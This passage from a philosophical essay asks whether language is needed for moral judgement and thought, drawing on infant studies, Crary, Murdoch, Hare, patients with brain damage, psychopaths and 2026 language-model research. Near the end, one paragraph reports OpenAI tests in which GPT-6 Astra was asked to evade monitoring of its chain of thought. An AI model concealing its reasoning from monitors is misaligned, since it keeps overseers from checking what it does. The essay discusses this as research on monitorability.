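| *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* | 5½ to 10½ months | Reaching, hill scene | About 49% |
| Woo and colleagues | 11 months | Looking, ball scene | 22 of 24 |

Woo and colleagues maintain that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, still find an overall preference for helpers when they include studies that found none. However, researchers publish successes more readily than failures, which can inflate a pooled result. The 37 laboratories avoided this problem by committing to their plan beforehand, so the original finding with the hill now looks doubtful. Infants may still prefer helpers in other scenes, or when they are slightly older.

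Their preference may also be fairly crude. In another experiment by Woo and colleagues, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and the infants showed no clear sign of noticing the change.

Even a reliable preference would not amount to a moral judgement. An infant can prefer the helper without thinking the hinderer did anything wrong, just as she can prefer her grandmother's singing to her uncle's without blaming him. Expectations about how someone will treat other people would be better evidence. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, showed infants aged 12 to 24 months an aggressor, a victim and a protector. The infants expected the protector and the victim to share things out equally later on. They expected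 the aggressor to be unfair in one experiment, but had no clear expectation in the next. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that infants take helping as a sign of who is close to whom, rather than of who is good.

Studies of animals are just as mixed. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* reports no preference in the hill scene, though it cites other research in which chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous person to a selfish one. Children give much clearer evidence from about the age of three, when they can already talk. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* notes that from this age they report antisocial acts and protest against them.

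### Verdicts without reasons

Studies of adults can test a different claim, that people need reasons they can put into words to reach a moral verdict. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once. They use contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. About a fifth of the students said this was all right. When the others gave a reason, such as the danger of having a disabled child, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many students dropped one reason after another and still insisted that the act was wrong, and some said they couldn't explain why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

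Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) object that most people don't believe the story's assurances. A student may reasonably think that the brother and sister took a serious risk, even if no harm came of it. She then has a reason for her verdict that the interviewer never answered. This objection probably means that fewer people are truly dumbfounded, but it doesn't show that students worked out their reasons before reaching a verdict. The students who abandoned several reasons in turn were apparently looking for support for a verdict they had already reached. A defender of Habermas can point out that this search suggests they felt answerable for the verdict.

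Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene (2012) studied how visual and verbal thinking affect judgements about dilemmas in which someone can save several people only by sacrificing one. In their first experiment, people who were relatively better at remembering pictures than words were more likely to condemn the sacrifice. In the second, participants judged the dilemmas while doing a visual memory task, a verbal memory task or neither. They were less likely to condemn the sacrifice during the visual task than during the verbal task or with no task. A third experiment suggested that this is because people tend to picture the victim more than those who would be saved.

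The visual task had more effect than the verbal one, which suggests that people rely more on mental pictures than on inner speech when they condemn the sacrifice. But the participants had to read the dilemmas, so they needed language to find out what they were judging. Keeping words in mind may also leave much of the language network free, as Kean and colleagues say of repeating syllables. The results don't show whether people use words when they approve of the sacrifice because it saves more lives.

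### Responding, judging and justifying

A cook sees the owner of her restaurant take money from the waiters' tip jar. She feels uneasy on the waiters' behalf and moves the jar out of his reach. She also judges that he has wronged them. Later she tells him so. He says he was only recovering the cost of some broken glasses, and she answers that the waiters never agreed to pay for them.

The cook's unease and her moving the jar are examples of moral responsiveness, which means feeling and acting in response to something that matters morally. None of the arguments from Aristotle to Habermas shows that this needs language. Grace the elephant may well have had it, although the evidence from monkeys and infants is weaker than it first appeared. However, what a creature can respond to can depend on language. Grace could see Eleanor on the ground, but tips, like Ruth's promise, involve agreements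 that people make largely in words, so an elephant that watched the owner empty the jar would see nothing wrong.

A moral verdict requires more than unease, because the cook must distinguish what is wrong from what she merely dislikes. Haidt's students suggest that people can reach a verdict without being able to state a reason, and Amit and Greene's experiments suggest that inner speech doesn't always produce the verdict. But all the participants had language. To test whether people can still reach verdicts after losing language, researchers could show S.A. and G.S. silent films of people cheating and sharing, and ask them to sort the films using gestures. They would probably succeed, since they kept so much of their other reasoning.

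It is much less clear whether a creature that never had language could make an ethical judgement. It would have to treat some actions as wrong even when it gained from them, for example by objecting when a companion stole food to share with it. Without such behaviour, observers have little reason to credit it with more than likes and dislikes. This is evidential dependence. Taylor's argument adds a plausible case for developmental dependence, because children learn distinctions such as that between tact and cowardice mostly from people who talk about them.

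Justifying a verdict to others depends constitutively on language, or on symbols that people can combine almost as freely. The cook could point at the jar and shake her head, but without words she could hardly convey that the waiters had never agreed to pay for the glasses. Habermas is right about this, though partly because by justification he means an exchange of claims and objections.

Ethical competence, understood as noticing what matters, judging it for the right reasons and acting on the judgement, doesn't include being able to justify oneself. Someone could in principle have it and be unable to defend any of her judgements, but she would find it hard to learn of her mistakes. Suppose the waiters had agreed, at a meeting on the cook's day off, to pay for the glasses. The cook could discover this by accusing the owner and listening to his answer. If she could only move the jar, she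 might go on thinking he was a thief.

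## Does mastering ethical words bring ethical sensitivity with it?

The restaurant owner who emptied the tip jar can use the word "fair" as well as his cook can. He complains of unfairness when a supplier overcharges him, and he might give new staff a good talk on treating one another fairly. Perhaps he has mastered the word but lacks the sensitivity that should go with it, or perhaps he hasn't fully mastered it, because he fails to see that emptying the jar was unfair.

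The American philosopher Alice Crary makes the most ambitious argument for linking mastery of ethical words to ethical sensitivity. In *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007), she argues that everyone who learns a language acquires a moral outlook from it, even from words that have nothing to do with morality.

### What children learn along with words

Crary takes her view of language largely from Stanley Cavell. In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell describes pointing to a kitten and saying "kitty" to his young daughter, who pointed and repeated the word. A few weeks later she smiled at a piece of fur, stroked it and said "kitty". Cavell suggests that she may have meant that the fur was like a kitten, or that soft things are nice, or that she remembered how pleased he had been when she said the word, so she need not have been mistaken about what kittens are. She was still learning what the people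 around her treat as similar and what they think is worth remarking on.

Crary, in *Cavell and Critique*, explains that Cavell distinguishes learning what people call things from "maturation", his term for developing a more sophisticated view of the world. Small children have to do both at once. According to Cavell, speakers must share, among other things, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous, what counts as a rebuke and what counts as forgiveness. A boy who says "sorry" after every push, and sees nothing odd in pushing again at once, has only learned a sound that ends a scolding. He needs some idea of forgiveness before he can use the word properly.

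The same is true of words with no connection to feelings. Crary (2018), in *Wittgenstein Goes to Frankfurt (and Finds Something Useful to Say)*, borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Winch. A teacher points out of an aeroplane window and says "Mount Everest". The learner can't tell whether this is the name of one mountain or a word for mountains in general. Telling her to go on using it "in the same way" won't help until she has a feel for which similarities matter. Wittgenstein makes a similar point with a pupil who has learned to add 2, but who continues after 1000 with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. A further rule from his teacher will help only if he applies it as other people do.

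J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) gives an example closer to ethics. Someone can plead that she trod on a snail inadvertently, but not that she trod on a baby inadvertently. Her lapse of attention may be the same in both cases, but the excuse fails for the baby because people ought to take far more care around babies. A speaker who offered it would show that she had missed something about babies as well as about the word. The difference between shooting a neighbour's donkey by mistake and by accident matters ethically too. A man who shoots it by mistake should have looked more closely, while one who shoots it by accident should have thought about what might move into his line of fire. Austin believed that ordinary words preserve distinctions that people have found worth drawing over many generations, though he warned that superstition and error get into language too.

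Crary's argument can now be stated premise by premise:

1. To apply a concept correctly in a new case, a speaker needs a sense of which similarities to earlier cases matter.
2. No rule can replace this sense, because she would need the same sense to apply the rule.
3. Her sense of what matters is part of her practical orientation to the world, which includes what she notices and cares about.
4. Such an orientation always contains some view of what matters most in life or how best to live, and this is a moral outlook.
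5. So anyone who learns a language acquires a moral outlook, which she may express in any of her words.

Crary thinks that people can think morally without making moral judgements. Kirchin's review of her book, also titled *Beyond Moral Judgment*, discusses her use of Gilbert Ryle's essay on Jane Austen. Ryle calls Elizabeth Bennet dangerously cocksure and finds her sister Jane so diffident that she doesn't realise when people are taking advantage of her. "Cocksure" and "diffident" would not appear on most lists of moral terms, but Ryle is plainly thinking about the sisters' moral characters.

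### Is every outlook a moral one?

The premises about concepts and rules are plausible, but the inference from a shared sense of similarity to a shared view of how to live is much weaker. A pupil who correctly writes 1002 after 1000 when adding 2 shares his teacher's sense of what counts as going on in the same way, but we can't infer from this whether he would cheat at cards.

Kirchin makes the objection in a general form. He accepts that only people who take part in a practice can judge whether someone is using its concepts correctly. But he finds no clear reason in Crary's book to reject the possibility that distinct moral sensitivities guide the use of moral concepts and non-moral sensitivities guide the rest. He also complains that Crary never explains what makes a concept moral, although her main claim relies on the contrast between moral and non-moral concepts. Crary could answer that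 children don't acquire these sensitivities separately. A girl who shares out sweets is learning to count and to be fair at the same time. This describes most childhoods well, but someone might still acquire one sensitivity without the other.

Grau, in *Critical Study of Beyond Moral Judgment, by Alice Crary*, is more sympathetic, but thinks that "moral" is the wrong word. He argues that people who learn a language acquire a capacity for evaluative thought, and that moral thought is only a part of this. By the same argument, they would also acquire an aesthetic outlook, which might show in how they talk about any subject. Grau adds that philosophers usually distinguish what makes a life meaningful from what makes an action right. For example, a woman may believe that nothing matters more than chess without thinking that people who don't play are doing wrong. Crary told Grau that she was happy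 to say "evaluative", as long as he accepted that any piece of language may contribute to moral thinking. The change matters little for her own purposes, but it greatly weakens the case that mastering language is sufficient for ethical sensitivity, because someone can value many things and still fail to notice when other people are suffering.

A moral outlook can also be bad. Slaveholders in Virginia learned English in the ordinary way, and in doing so learned whose pain was worth mentioning. Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, starts from the fact that people take their values from their families and societies, and that some of these values come from unjust institutions. She defines moral literacy as a learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judgement and action. She contrasts literacy with speech, which children acquire naturally by living among other people. Herman says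 someone who can name and date the great operas is not musically literate if she can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi. The restaurant owner's talk on fairness may be a similarly limited accomplishment.

Crary doesn't deny that fluent speakers can be insensitive. In a review that shares the title of her book, *Beyond Moral Judgment*, Richter explains that for Crary, bad moral thinking often consists in blindness, lack of imagination or deafness to irony. She regards these as failures of the intellect, not merely a lack of the right emotions. In her 2018 article, Crary discusses the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on sexual violence against black women in the United States. People who know what "rape" means may not appreciate how badly it harms these women. According to Crenshaw, understanding that harm also takes a vivid sense of the history that has made black women vulnerable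 and led others to disbelieve them. So even if learning English has given people a moral outlook, they may still have a good deal to learn about what matters.

### Applying "cruel" to new cases

Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "spiteful" seem the most likely to bring ethical sensitivity with them. They express what philosophers call thick ethical concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that these two parts could be separated. In his view, "cruel" describes actions by ordinary features, such as causing pain, and also expresses disapproval. If so, someone who cared nothing for ethics could learn which actions the word applies to and ignore the disapproval.

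John McDowell, who also thinks that upbringing teaches people what counts as a reason, attacked this theory in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). An imaginary example illustrates his argument. An outsider learns the word "cruel" from three cases: boys pull the wings off a fly, a farmer leaves a dog chained up without water, and a teacher reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class. The outsider guesses that "cruel" means "deliberately causing pain". But a dentist who has run out of anaesthetic may knowingly hurt a patient while treating an abscess, and nobody calls him cruel. The definition may also fail to cover the farmer, who might never have thought about the dog.

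The outsider next tries "causing suffering without a good enough reason". This fits the cases better, but now she has to know which reasons are good enough. Preventing measles justifies giving a child a painful injection, but amusing the child's uncle doesn't justify pinching her. The outsider also has to see why reading out the letter belongs on the list, since it didn't physically hurt the pupil. Each time she revises her rule, she has to judge what people should be spared and what could justify hurting them. McDowell concludes that cruel actions may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding why people object to cruelty.

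However, McDowell requires the outsider only to understand an objection, not to share it. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams took a similar view in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He held that an observer of another society must grasp in imagination the point of its thick concepts to anticipate how people will use them, but need not adopt its values. A school bully, for example, knows which remark will humiliate a new boy. He may apply "cruel" as accurately as his teachers do, and make the remark because it is cruel.

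An outsider might learn to predict the use of "cruel" without understanding the concern behind it. In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the actions to which an ethical word applies must share some pattern in their ordinary features, however complicated, because otherwise nobody could have learned the word from a limited number of examples. If they are right, an outsider such as an anthropologist or a language model might pick up the pattern from enough examples. McDowell's followers can reply that children learn from few examples because they already share many of the reactions of the people teaching them, so they don't need to detect a complicated pattern.

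This reply is plausible for children, but it doesn't show that an outsider would fail. She would need many more examples and would probably make mistakes in unfamiliar cases. Suppose an online shop sends a widow a reminder of her husband's birthday. Most people would call this thoughtless. If the manager kept sending reminders after she had begged him to stop, they might well call it cruel. Imagining how it would feel to open the message makes the difference easier to see. But if the outsider kept judging such cases correctly, it would be hard to deny that she had mastered the word. Denying it merely because the outsider didn't care about the widow would make caring part of mastery by definition.

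### The mother-in-law's second look

Iris Murdoch's best-known example concerns a woman who has known all the relevant words for most of her life. In "The Idea of Perfection" (1964), a mother, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, though she always behaves perfectly towards her. Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated or that D has died, so that any change happens only in M's mind. M then reflects that she may be snobbish, and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

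M would have done equally well on a vocabulary test before and after this change. She already knew the difference between "juvenile" and "youthful", and could no doubt have applied it fairly to a stranger's wife. Jealousy kept her from applying it fairly to D, and language lessons would not have helped with that. Murdoch thinks that people can spend their lives deepening their grasp of a word such as "good", and Crary extends this idea to all concepts. On their view, one could say that M's mastery of "spontaneous" had deepened. But if mastery has no limit and includes seeing people justly, it brings sensitivity with it only because it is defined to include sensitivity. If mastery is just the ability to use words correctly in new situations, M's was already very good, though jealousy interfered with it in D's case.

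The example also raises the question of whether M's later description of D is more accurate or only kinder. Murdoch admits that some people would say M was deluding herself, but she has in mind a woman who looks again out of justice or love. Crary would allow that M's later description can be objective. Philosophers often suppose that people see the world as it is only when they set aside their own feelings and perspectives, but Crary argues that nobody can do this completely, because even a pupil adding 2 relies on a sense of what is similar. She therefore thinks that moral descriptions can be objective in a "wide" sense, even if only people with certain responses can see that they are true.

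Grau accepts Crary's criticism of the narrower conception but asks what makes wide objectivity objective. Crary says a new way of seeing is rational if it helps people make better sense of their moral lives. A film that teaches its viewers to see a minority as vermin also gives them a new way of seeing, and many may feel that it makes sense of their lives. Grau complains that Crary says too little about how to distinguish such manipulation from a novel that rightly widens its readers' sympathies.

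Crary leaves such questions to people's ordinary ways of finding out how things are. These work fairly well for M, because she can name the faults that distorted her view. Tsilipakos (2018), in *Social Criticism, Moral Reasoning and the Literary Form*, reads Murdoch along these lines. For M, he says, seeing D as she really is means removing her own prejudices, and it doesn't follow that everyone would come to describe D in the same terms. He argues against Crary that calling values "objective" or "world-guided" does not help settle a conflict, since the rival values may be equally world-guided. One sister may think it cruel to move their confused mother out of her home, and the other may think it cruel to leave her there alone. Both are describing something real, and perhaps neither has a prejudice to remove. The sisters have mastered the word "cruel" equally well and still disagree about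 what to do.

Grau suspects deepening one's concepts could even make disagreement worse. Murdoch writes that as people understand a moral word better, they move towards "increasing privacy". She believed they would all still be approaching a single reality, but Grau finds no such faith in Crary. Grau suggests people may sometimes have to make a concept thinner instead of deepening it. His example, from Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006), is Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation. The Crow had associated courage with a way of life that ended when the United States took control of them. On Lear's account, Plenty Coups led his people through this by developing a less culturally specific idea of courage that they could still live by. He could not have worked out what courage required in his new circumstances from the old concept alone, even if he had mastered it perfectly.

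### Saying "ought" and meaning it

Hare gives a different reason for doubting that fluency is enough. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he argues that someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the action to herself, and will do it if the occasion arises and she is physically and psychologically able. Suppose a man says every Sunday that he ought to visit his father in a care home. He has a car and a free afternoon, but he always stays in to watch football. Hare would say that unless something prevents the man from going, he is not using "ought" in its full sense. He may be using it in inverted commas, to report what people expect of sons.

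If Hare is right, someone could use ethical words flawlessly for years and never make a sincere moral judgement. Critics object that the son may sincerely believe he ought to go to the care home and not care enough to do it. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker stressed that depression or exhaustion can destroy a person's desire to do what she still sees as good. Hare can say that a severely depressed son is psychologically unable to go. That is a fair reply, but unless Hare has an independent way to tell inability from unwillingness, he could say the same of anyone who seemed to judge sincerely and then failed to act. The two sides disagree about how to classify the son, but both can agree that his command of the word "ought" hasn't made him go.

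Sincerity and commitment aren't enough for ethical sensitivity either. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a fanatical Nazi who believes that all Jews ought to be killed, and who agrees that he ought to be killed himself if he turns out to be Jewish. This man means what he says and would act on it, so he meets Hare's conditions for a sincere moral judgement, yet he is appallingly insensitive to what he is doing. Hare conceded that he couldn't refute him by logic alone, though he thought that few people would really accept the judgement once they imagined themselves as the victims.

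### When brain damage separates judgement from conduct

A patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, shows that a person can give good answers and still make bad decisions. He was a successful accountant until the age of 35, when surgeons removed a large tumour and much of the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence remained well above average, but he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, against his family's advice, and lost his savings. He also lost several jobs and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He would compare menus and seating plans, drive past each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

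Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of solutions to social problems, foresee the consequences of actions, work out how a character could achieve a social goal, and predict how cartoon scenes would continue. They also asked him about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life. EVR did as well as healthy people or better, and his moral reasoning was at least as advanced as that of most adults. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), where Damasio calls him Elliot, EVR lists many good ways to deal with a problem and then remarks that he still wouldn't know what to do.

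Damasio's explanation is that EVR had lost the bodily feelings that normally steer people away from bad options. Other explanations are possible, because the tests were easier than life. The researchers had already picked out the important facts, nothing happened while he was thinking, and he never had to live with his choice. His case shows that someone can discuss a described dilemma well and still lack practical judgement. It is weaker evidence about ethics, since most of his failures were imprudent rather than unkind. EVR had also learned to speak before his brain was damaged, so Crary could say that he acquired a moral outlook in the usual way and later lost the ability to act on it.

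Two people who suffered similar damage in infancy provide a better test of her argument. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied a woman whose brain was injured when a vehicle ran over her at 15 months, and a man who had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal scores on standard tests of intelligence and language. As adults they lied and stole, showed little remorse and neglected their children. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, and thought mainly about how to avoid punishment.

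They had apparently learned nearly all their language after the damage, so ordinary linguistic development had not given them ordinary ethical sensitivity. Crary could reply that standard language tests measure things like vocabulary and comprehension, so they might have missed trouble applying "cruel" or "selfish" in unfamiliar cases. That is possible, and two people are too few to generalise much from. But the more subtle their supposed difficulty with language, the harder it is to believe that it explains the thefts and the neglected children.

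### Do psychopaths understand "wrong"?

Psychopaths feel little guilt or concern for others and often manipulate them. Many speak fluently and charmingly. Philosophers have used them as examples of people who know what is wrong and don't care, but some psychologists have suspected that they don't fully grasp the difference between a moral wrong and a broken rule.

The usual test comes from research on children. An experimenter asks whether hitting another child would be all right if the teacher allowed it, then asks the same about talking in class. Even most four-year-olds say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. James Blair (1995) put questions of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopaths, surprisingly, treated every act as wrong, whatever the authorities allowed.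 They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

Blair thought the psychopaths might have been trying to show that they had learned the rules. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this incentive in a study of 109 prison inmates. They told the inmates that half of the listed acts were morally wrong, and asked them to pick out the acts that would be wrong even without any rule against them. An inmate could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the inmates did, although some components of the score were related to slightly worse performance.

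Other research suggests that any difference is small. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, including many that used moral dilemmas, and found only weak correlations. The original test also has problems. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about an officer who whipped a drunken sailor on a ship 300 years ago. More people accepted the whipping if the captain allowed it. So authority sometimes affects whether ordinary adults judge a harmful act to be wrong, and being influenced in this way can't by itself show that someone lacks moral concepts.

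Success on the test is hard to interpret too. An inmate might pick out the right acts by reporting what other people condemn, which is what Hare meant by using a moral word in inverted commas. Crary's defenders could therefore say that psychopaths have only a shallow grasp of "wrong". But a swindler who preys on lonely people has to recognise loneliness, gain his victims' trust and know what will shame them into silence. He seems to understand a good deal of what "cruel" and "betrayal" mean to them. Psychologists could test how much he understands by asking him to apply such words to unfamiliar cases, such as the repeated reminders to the widow, and comparing his answers with those of people who would feel sorry for her.

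## Do language models show that linguistic skill brings thought with it?

Unlike the people discussed so far, language models start with text, and the best write as fluently as educated people. If mastering a language brings thought with it, these models should be able to think.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish two senses of being good at a language. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of its rules and patterns. A speaker shows it when she says "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" and makes the verb agree with "keys" instead of the closer "cabinet". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in real situations. She needs functional competence to see that if her husband has taken the keys to work, nobody can open the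 cabinet until this evening. That conclusion takes reasoning and some knowledge of keys, neither of which is specific to language.

The distinction rests on evidence from brain scans and aphasia, to which two members of the group, Fedorenko and Ivanova, have contributed. People usually learn what others think from what they say, so they tend to assume that long, coherent text comes from a thinker. Some assumed this even about Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. This inference is a fallacy, because it fails if something with formal competence alone can produce fluent text. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding from a model's bad arithmetic that it hasn't learned English.

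Mastering a language takes some knowledge of the world and some ability to draw inferences. For example, nobody could understand a request to feed a parking meter without knowing a little about meters. A language model that had fully mastered the word "feed" would therefore need some knowledge and inference too, or something equivalent in a machine. But even if a model had both, that wouldn't show that learning the language had produced them.

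When the group first circulated its paper in 2023, the gap between the two competences was wide. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three-digit ones. Models would write that Arthur doesn't own a dog and then describe the dog. They recognised the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was too. Models also seemed to pass false-belief tasks, but they did worse than chance once critics added simple controls, such as telling the absent character where the object now was.

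### The results of 2026

These weaknesses are no longer typical of the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, solved 13% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model, that the model scored 97.6% on a revised version of the set.

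OpenAI's models may have seen some of the answers, because OpenAI funded the collection and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. But five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. A score of 97.6% is also too high to come only from the problems OpenAI had access to, unless the revision removed most of the held-back ones. OpenAI also says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240, so Astra can't have copied the new one from its training text.

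Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, uses very little language. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra, using its own software to connect the model to the games, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the benchmark's own testers put the model at 63%. Even that is about twice the 30.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

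Models may still get these answers for the wrong reasons. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys evidence that models capable of advanced mathematics have failed on slight variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such failures suggest that a model has learned a familiar puzzle instead of the principle behind it. However, people also rely on familiar content. They do better on the four-card task when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about vowels and odd numbers, and Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in models.

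Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it reaches an answer. Millière and Buckner describe a small network that learned to follow chains of assignments in simple computer programs, where *a* equals *b*, *b* equals *c*, and *c* equals 7. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a general procedure that worked for any variables and values, which is much of what people mean by a rule of inference. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary text had a general mechanism for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world could override it when a valid conclusion was false.

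### What did language contribute?

Even if Astra reasons, its linguistic skill may not have produced that reasoning. OpenAI credits the model to both its initial training and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Astra also works from what is on a computer screen, and Epoch AI let the models in its earlier tests search the web and run programs. We therefore can't tell how much of any reasoning Astra does comes from its linguistic skill.

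Models' first training only taught them to predict text, but it would be equally wrong to conclude from this that they can't reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Predicting the last line of a detective story, for example, may require working out who committed the crime.

Even if a network trained only on text learned to reason, that would not settle whether linguistic skill brings thought with it. Text contains proofs, recipes, quarrels and repair instructions, and Mahowald and colleagues note that people can gain a great deal of non-linguistic knowledge from language. A network might likewise learn to reason from the worked arguments in its training text, with little help from its mastery of grammar or vocabulary.

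To isolate the contribution of language, researchers would need to train several networks of the same design and size, and give none of them images, tools or practice at tasks:

1. The first network would learn from ordinary text.
2. The second would learn from text with the proofs, calculations and explanations removed, and continue training until it used grammar and words as well as the first.
3. The third would learn to predict sequences that aren't language, such as moves in games.

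The researchers would then give all three some unfamiliar problems in a form each could process. If the second did as well as the first, linguistic skill would look close to sufficient for solving them. If it did much worse, the first's advantage would come from what the text was about. If the third did just as well, learning to predict any richly structured sequence might be enough.

Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position on the board from the network's internal states. When they altered the state for one square, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. It had therefore learned, without language, something about a world beyond its list of symbols. Later work found that it tracked the board using many local rules, some of which conflicted, and nobody has found evidence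 that it plans ahead.

Small models are also useful because researchers know exactly what they were trained on. In a competition described by Mahowald and colleagues, one model trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. If such a model reasoned far worse than a ten-year-old, that would be good evidence that formal competence doesn't bring reasoning with it. The companies that make the largest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't run this kind of test on those models.

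### Do models reason in words?

People doing long division write down each step because they can't hold them all in their heads. Developers now train language models to write out similar steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This greatly improves the models' performance on hard problems, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they reason in sentences.

However, Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Writing out steps may help partly because it lets the network do more computation before it answers.

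The best models can also do without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (the abbreviation stands for "chain of thought") gives accuracy on several kinds of problem when the models had to answer without written reasoning:

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
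| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The post estimates that Astra can solve about half of the problems that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of problems, which left the researchers too few hard ones to find its limit. They added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered one estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some problems of that length. The post also mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

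The researchers also tried adding numbers, counting up from 1, after each question. With 500 of them, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so they can only have helped by letting the network do more computation.

Written reasoning still seems to matter for harder problems. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra needing fewer written steps. But Astra still appeared to have difficulty concealing the reasoning that complex tasks required. If the written steps did not help it complete those tasks, it should have been able to leave them out.

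Models might also use words internally. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several versions of Claude, the model made by their own company, Anthropic. Such a network processes text in layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every fragment of the text, which later layers read and change. The researchers asked how a small change to this list would affect what the model was likely to say, then or later. They averaged the effects over a thousand passages:

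$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, ℓ is the layer, *t* is a position in the text, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Combining this average with the step that normally turns the final list into words gives a pattern of numbers for each word in the model's vocabulary. The pattern for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" when the occasion arises, even if it is about to say something else.

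The researchers then gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, swapping the patterns produced the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of trials with two of the models and 54% with a smaller one.

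The word patterns made up only a small part of the numbers that represented each intermediate idea. To test whether this part mattered more than the rest, the researchers used another method to build a fuller representation of each idea, then split it into the part made of word patterns and everything else. Swapping the word-pattern part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping everything else changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they kept the swap from affecting the word patterns later in the processing.

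Hurlburt could only collect reports of inner speech, whereas these researchers changed the model's word patterns, which changed its conclusions. But this doesn't show that the model thinks in sentences. The method finds about 25 active words at a time and no grammar connecting them. It was also bound to find words, because it looks for states that dispose the model to say particular words. A woman who pictures a spider is also disposed to say "spider" if asked what she is thinking about, and she may not be thinking in English. When the model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the pattern for the English word "big" appeared before it answered in Chinese. This looks more like a concept that several languages share than a silent sentence in one of them.

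### Why the brain is a poor guide to a network

S.A. and G.S. could reason after losing their grammar, but their cases can't rule out a system that reasons with the same machinery it uses for text.

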